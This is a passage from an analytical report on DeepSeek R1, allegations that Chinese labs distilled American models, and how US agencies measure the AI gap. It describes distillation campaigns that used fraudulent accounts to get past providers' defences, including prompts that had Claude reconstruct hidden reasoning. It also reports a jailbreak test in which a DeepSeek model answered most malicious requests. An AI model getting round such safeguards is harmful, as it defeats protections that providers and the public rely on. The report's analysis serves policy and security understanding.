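DeepSeek answered the charge in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They admitted that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said DeepSeek had not added any on purpose.

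Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

The denial is fairly narrow. It covers reasoning examples from OpenAI but doesn't address other companies' models or the examples that turned V3 into an assistant, some of which DeepSeek reused in R1 for subjects such as writing.

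The accusations grew more specific in February 2026. OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences, Taipei Times (2026) reported from Bloomberg. Just Security, a website on law and national security, quotes a passage from OpenAI's disclosure about DeepSeek employees who wrote code to collect the outputs of American models automatically.

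Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through data attached to the accounts' requests. DeepSeek's share was over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total.

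Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's campaign, so its evidence may be unrelated to R1. Even if all 150,000 exchanges took place in 2024 and each produced one usable example, they would amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used in R1's third stage. Anthropic also had an interest in the claim, because it supports export controls and used the same post to argue that distillation makes them look less effective than they are.

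The American government took a side in September 2026, when the NSA (its electronic spying agency), CISA (its civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns "since at least 2024" to train both V3 and R1, which contradicts DeepSeek if the campaigns collected reasoning examples from OpenAI. The agencies may well have seen company records or secret intelligence that would settle the matter, but outsiders can't check the conclusion in their summary.

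Even if the accusers are right about the distillation campaigns, they could be wrong about what made R1 good. Distilled examples may have improved V3 or R1's writing, but R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without worked examples, was already nearly as good as R1 in mathematics. A sceptic can reply that we have only DeepSeek's word for how it trained R1-Zero, which is why replications such as the one at Berkeley matter.

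### Why hidden reasoning is hard to copy

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A rival that collected thousands of o1's answers would have a list of questions and numbers, perhaps with a short, tidy solution for each. Training on that list can teach a model to write tidy solutions. It doesn't show the model how to try an approach, notice that it's failing and start again, because OpenAI hid that part of o1's output from customers.

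DeepSeek's own experiments show how useful a strong model's reasoning is for training other models. Alibaba's base model did far better on AIME when DeepSeek trained it on R1's chains of thought than after RL alone. If OpenAI had shown o1's reasoning in full, a competitor might have come close to o1's performance by training on it, without discovering the RL recipe.

OpenAI's protection had gaps. Nolan suggested that even the step-by-step style of o1's visible answers could have helped train a rival. A strong model can also grade answers, as a reward model does in RL, and Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to do this against a list of criteria. A customer can also ask for the reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Reasoning reconstructed this way is probably less useful for training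 than the original, since the model already knows the answer and can leave out the wrong turns.

These attempts have continued. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that on 30 September 2026 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that the campaign dated back to July, targeted hidden reasoning, and involved related activity by more than 15,000 users. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

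Defences seem to help. Anthropic said early evidence showed its new safeguards cutting distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. That is the company's own estimate, and it can't include campaigns the company failed to notice.

Distillation has limits even when nobody blocks it. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, found the practice widespread in Chinese industry. Reuters wrote that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

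### Why DeepSeek published

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed users its model's whole chain of thought, which was unusual then, Taboga notes. It also let anyone train on R1's chain of thought.

In his July 2024 interview, Liang said he doubted that secrecy protects a company for long. He thought DeepSeek's advantage lay in its staff and their experience, which competitors would struggle to copy. In his view, the company lost little by publishing, and doing so helped with hiring because engineers are proud when other people build on their work.

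Liang also had a national argument. In a passage Mok quotes, he said Nvidia owed its position to a community of Western companies and researchers as well as to its own efforts. He said Chinese chips had stalled for lack of such a community, and that China needed to build one. He thought that as the country grew richer, it should contribute to technology instead of living off others' contributions.

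There is no reason to doubt that Liang meant this, but openness also suited DeepSeek. The company was behind OpenAI and little known, so it had no lead to protect, and free weights were the quickest way to get people to use its models. Liang will find his view harder to hold if DeepSeek ever gets clearly ahead.

So far he has stuck to it. Guo and colleagues released R1-Zero and samples of the training data along with R1, and DeepSeek was still releasing model weights when it previewed V4 in April 2026. Any restrictions seem to have applied to the staff. American press reports in March 2025 said some employees could no longer travel abroad freely because High-Flyer was holding their passports. If the reports are right, someone in China thought DeepSeek's engineers knew things worth protecting that weren't in the papers. That makes sense, because DeepSeek has never released its training code,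 and engineers who change employers take with them what they learned from years of failed experiments.

### The leads nobody counts

R1 surprised people because they had overlooked published work, so the episode shows little about whether a company can hide work it doesn't publish.

The 130 days have a similar weakness as a measure of secrecy. A developer's full lead has two parts:

$$\text{full lead} = \text{time before the announcement} + \text{time a rival then needs to catch up}$$

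For o1, only the part of the lead that came after its launch is public. The part before the launch could be long. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and that it could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters later identified Q* as the project that became Strawberry, the code name the press used for o1 before its launch. If the method was already working by November 2023, OpenAI's full lead over DeepSeek was about 14 months, more than three times the figure usually given. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the project had got. But the leak of its existence, ten months before the launch, notably didn't lead to a rival.

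GPT-4 is a clearer case because OpenAI has said that it finished training the model in August 2022. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, ran on an older model, so the public was impressed that winter by a model OpenAI had already surpassed. Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing in February but confirmed this only on the day of the official release.

Many people knew about GPT-4 before its release, including Microsoft staff and dozens of outside testers, and there were rumours. Still, for about seven months almost nobody else could say what the model could do, until OpenAI chose to reveal it.

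Estimates of how long AI secrets last have to rely on cases like these, in which the developer eventually disclosed the capability or somebody leaked it. They miss any capability that a company developed, used internally and never mentioned, so the known cases can't show that AI secrets usually get out. DeepSeek also kept its secret, though only briefly. Outsiders expected an open reasoning model, but nobody is known to have found out how good R1 was before the company announced it.

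### When silence gives a secret away

Hiding a result can also draw attention to it. In the best-known example, American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in 1940 so that Germany wouldn't learn from them. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched a university library for foreign responses to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

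It is uncertain how much Flyorov's letter achieved. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941, so he was partly confirming what Moscow had heard. He could learn only that other countries took the idea seriously. The details of how to build a bomb came in large part from espionage.

Flyorov could learn something from the silence because physicists normally published. American AI companies had mostly stopped publishing by the time of o1. OpenAI had declined to give GPT-4's size or training method in 2023, so its silence on RL in 2024 was not unusual. Silence from DeepSeek would stand out far more, because it has published a detailed report with nearly every major model.

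### Models that companies announce but hold back

In January 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company protected its technology partly through "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models". By 2026 this policy had become more visible. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model that September, but Axios reported that the company would limit the most powerful cyber tools to a small group.

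Holding back a model stops rivals from copying its outputs. The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their newest models, according to International Business Times UK. The claim is unverified, but even if it is true, the companies could have copied only abilities that customers could use.

Announcing a result still helps competitors, as the announcement of o1 did. Once a company publishes a score, everyone knows it is possible, and a dozen laboratories can use their chips and researchers to try to match it. A developer that wants to keep its whole lead also has to hide the result, which is hard for a company that needs to impress investors and customers.

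80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation worried about the risks of AI, estimates in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. It expects China to match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that first raised serious national security concerns, within months. By this estimate, the American lead in 2026 is only slightly longer than OpenAI's was in 2024, despite hidden reasoning and all the later defences against distillation.

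But the estimate depends on models that somebody has tested and reported on. If American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, the real gap is wider than the measured one, and the difference grows as they withhold more. Sacks has argued that every month counts because the United States is "only six to nine months ahead". He may be right, but he is relying on a number that American companies can change by deciding what to release.

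Anyone could download R1 and test it. If only the developer could run a model, a rival government would also have to guess whether the published scores were accurate, exaggerated to attract investors, or deliberately understated.

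## What the episode shows about detecting a rival's progress

DeepSeek was unusually easy to watch because it published its methods and gave away its models. In December 2024, one good analyst at an American agency, with fluent Chinese, some rented chips and no secret sources, could have reported quite a lot about the company, though less than it seems in hindsight.

### What an analyst could have found in December 2024

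DeepSeek wrote its main technical papers in English, so fluent Chinese would have helped mostly with interviews and press coverage. Chinese outlets had run flattering profiles of the company since 2023. According to The Cipher Brief, these covered, among other things, DeepSeek's aim of building human-level AI and its "massive" new office of 1,950 square metres. The aim was worth knowing, but the office was a weak clue, because at ten square metres per person it would hold about 195 people, which is ordinary for a start-up.

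The Cipher Brief also suggests that analysts could have started from local policy. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, runs China's largest "computing voucher" programme, which offers model developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing. The programme gave analysts a reason to watch Hangzhou, but not any particular company there.

The weights were better evidence than DeepSeek's own claims, because an analyst could test them without trusting the company. DeepSeek had been releasing models since November 2023, so anyone who had run the same tests on each one could have extrapolated from a year of progress. But it did not release V3 until 26 December 2024, so results for that model would probably have come in January, and they would have revealed little about reasoning.

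To test reasoning, the analyst would have needed DeepSeek's November preview, which had no public weights but allowed enough free messages a day for one person to enter a full year's AIME problems. New problems would have been better, since DeepSeek couldn't have trained on them. This test would have given the clearest warning available from public sources that month, by showing that a Chinese company was about ten weeks behind o1-preview.

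DeepSeek's prices were harder to interpret, because a low price may reflect either an efficient model or an owner willing to subsidize it. But V2's weights were public, so an analyst could have rented chips, measured what the model cost to run and compared that with what DeepSeek charged.

The names on DeepSeek's papers were also useful. Amy Zegart of Stanford told Economy that her research assistant wrote software to collect public information on the 223 people credited on five of the papers. Zegart found good data on 201 of them, and more than half had never trained outside China. Their citation counts suggested an experienced team that relied on fewer stars than the group behind an OpenAI paper she used for comparison. At least one of the five papers, R1's, came out after December, but the method would have worked on the earlier ones. The results would have weakened the idea that Chinese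 AI depends on people trained in America, but they would not have shown what the team was about to release.

Tracking chip purchases would have given only a minimum count of DeepSeek's chips. The V3 report and a Chinese broker's list covered some of them, but people still disagree about the total.

None of these sources would have supplied R1's final scores, full training recipe or release date. The analyst, like any specialist that New Year, could therefore have forecast only that DeepSeek would release a strong reasoning model within months and that it might match o1.

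### Two releases in two hundred

That analyst had one great advantage, which was knowing which company to watch. A real monitoring office would have to watch all of them.

Suppose that laboratories make 200 notable releases a year and that two of them matter enough to tell a president about. The office has a screening rule that catches 90% of the important releases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the rule is a fairly good one. In an average year it flags 1.8 of the two important releases and 19.8 of the other 198, so the office issues about 22 alerts. The chance that any one of them is real is:

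$$\frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 198} = \frac{1.8}{21.6} \approx 8\%$$

Catching every important release would raise the share of correct flags only to about 9%, because most flags would still come from the 198 releases that don't matter. For half its flags to be correct, the office would have to cut its rate of false flags from 10% to about 0.9%. Even then, it would have a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two important releases in any year.

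A second check helps much more. Suppose the office tests all 22 flagged models itself, and the tests keep 90% of the real cases and clear 90% of the false ones. About 1.6 real alerts and 2.0 false ones remain, so 45% of the remaining alerts are real. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the developer's own scores, a developer that exaggerates them will pass both, which is a good reason to test the weights.

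Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that everyone agrees which two releases mattered. Amodei thought V3 was more important than R1. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, released the same day as R1, nearly matched its mathematics scores, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

### What the United States set up after R1

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which gave a monitoring job to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CAISI, the plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, and to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and the security risks of using rivals' systems.

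CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 from May 2025 and a newer model, V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, CAISI also found an American model that did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average to run. When CAISI used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

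By then R1 was eight months old. Later evaluations came much faster.

| Model | Release | CAISI's first published results | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At most 30 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 |
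| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

The K3 test, which CAISI ran with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), was a smaller job because it covered only cyber skills. Also, as far as the public record shows, nobody had asked CAISI for such evaluations before July 2025. Still, CAISI went from taking eight months to taking one week.

Its usual method is simple. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes, it downloads the weights, runs them on servers it controls and repeats some of the developer's own tests to make sure that it has set the model up properly. Then it runs its own benchmarks. To combine them, CAISI (2026) borrows a technique from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

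$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

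The choice of tests explains much of the difference between two months and eight:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
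| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly keeps up on the first three benchmarks, which are well known and public, but falls well behind on the last three. Developers can't easily train for ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set or PortBench, because outsiders have little or no access to the questions. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the public tests, or V4 may just be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

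The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised CAISI's V4 report, which showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening. The article pointed to the independent Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed about constant, and said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The suspicion is understandable, because when the first evaluation came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

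As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA. Keeping PortBench private makes it hard to cheat on, but it also means nobody outside CAISI can repeat the test. The single ability score also depends partly on CAISI's choice to weight its five subject areas equally. Giving mathematics most of the weight would produce a much smaller gap from the same data.

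### What happened to the intelligence proposals

The Cipher Brief's opinion article proposed a more ambitious change than an evaluation office. The government would turn the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, a small unit under the Director of National Intelligence, into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The centre would analyse secret and public information together, plan what the intelligence agencies should collect, and act as their contact point for technology companies. The article also called for a yearly report to Congress and the public assessing which new technologies will matter most for American security.

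There is little sign that the government has done this. A later article in The Cipher Brief (2026) surveys American policy on military AI without mentioning such a centre. In it, Matthew Wein, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security, still calls for a strategy that would tell companies how the government assesses China's capabilities.

Some of the gaps have narrowed in other ways. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the intelligence agencies gave AI a prominent place and called China the "most capable competitor" in the field. That September, the FBI and the NSA signed a public advisory on Chinese distillation. CAISI has also built the kind of contact with companies that intelligence analysts lacked, and has tested non-public versions of American models with some of their safeguards switched off.

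### How large the measured gap is

Several groups now publish estimates of the gap, which nobody did very regularly in 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which it uses to compare open-weight models with the best closed ones and Chinese models with American ones. AISI's estimate, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and appears to rest on cyber tasks alone.

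| Who | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, as reported by NDTV | Leading open-weight Chinese models and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |

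The estimates of the gap are closer than they look. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2's cyber skills is at the bottom of AISI's range, and Epoch AI's seven-month average includes 2023 and 2024. The estimates differ more on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure open models have been catching up. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models were three months behind, so by its measure they have fallen slightly further behind.

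Months are also a rough measure of a lag. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports corresponds to eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded instead that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the report found that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025 and that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so this doesn't flatly contradict the other estimates. But a minister who saw only the Stanford figure would get the wrong idea of how CAISI and Epoch AI see the race.

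By November 2026 the gap may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates of up to nine months and attributed the widening to tighter rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation. Artificial Analysis, whose index the article cited, had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which accounts for some of the movement.

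All these figures describe released models, so they show only the minimum that each developer can do. DeepSeek, for example, had a version of R1 internally before it published one. Testers may also underestimate the models they have. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower until it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

Since both sides hold models back, the true gap is:

$$\text{true gap} = \text{measured gap} + \text{American models held back} - \text{Chinese models held back}$$

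Suppose the measured gap between released American and Chinese models is seven months. If American companies' unreleased models are three months ahead of their released ones, and Chinese companies' are one month ahead, the true gap is nine months. If the American figure is one month and the Chinese figure three, the true gap is five months. Carlos Perez, a security researcher at TrustedSec, made the same point to The Cipher Brief in 2026, saying that China has models that are not public and that the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than comparisons suggest. Public monitoring can improve only the measurement of the gap between released models.

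### The cost of a false alarm

In the example above, acting on all 22 alerts would mean about 20 false alarms a year, while ignoring them all would mean two missed warnings. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ignoring every alert is the better policy. Acting on every alert, as an office afraid of missing another R1 might have been tempted to do after January 2025, makes sense only if a missed warning does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. After the second round of testing, that threshold drops to about 1.2 times.

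False alarms do harm in practice too. Investors who took V3's $5.576 million for the price of DeepSeek's whole effort were reacting to a false alarm. Kimi K3 set off another in July 2026. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* noted that Moonshot's own benchmark results also put K3 close to models that were only a few weeks old, but warned readers not to take those results at face value.

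A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best American models on two tests. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of 41 known software flaws, the American models produced the most serious kind of attack about 20 times, and K3 never did. K3 had reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

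The alarm had some basis. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at the same cyber tasks, and it completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten. It fell in the index because rivals released stronger models. But K3 quickly became part of a policy argument. According to NDTV, David Sacks said the latest developments showed that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation.

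In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that many Americans are "still living in the DeepSeek shock" and mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. For example, people often cite China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, as a reason it will win, even though industry uses almost two thirds of the country's power and its laboratories are short of advanced chips, which extra electricity can't replace.

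The size of the lead matters to Qian because others use it to decide how careful to be. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Anyone who accepts that and believes the lead has vanished will conclude that there is no time for safety work, even if the belief rests on one good week for a Chinese model.

Qian relies heavily on benchmarks of released models, which wouldn't reveal an advance that a rival kept hidden. But any rival could be hiding an advance at any time, so this possibility doesn't help an official decide when to worry.

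Governments have more time than investors to assess a rival's progress. Someone who owned Nvidia shares in July 2026 had about a day before the price moved. An official deciding whether to rewrite export controls or drop a safety law could have waited the seven days that the K3 test took and lost very little.
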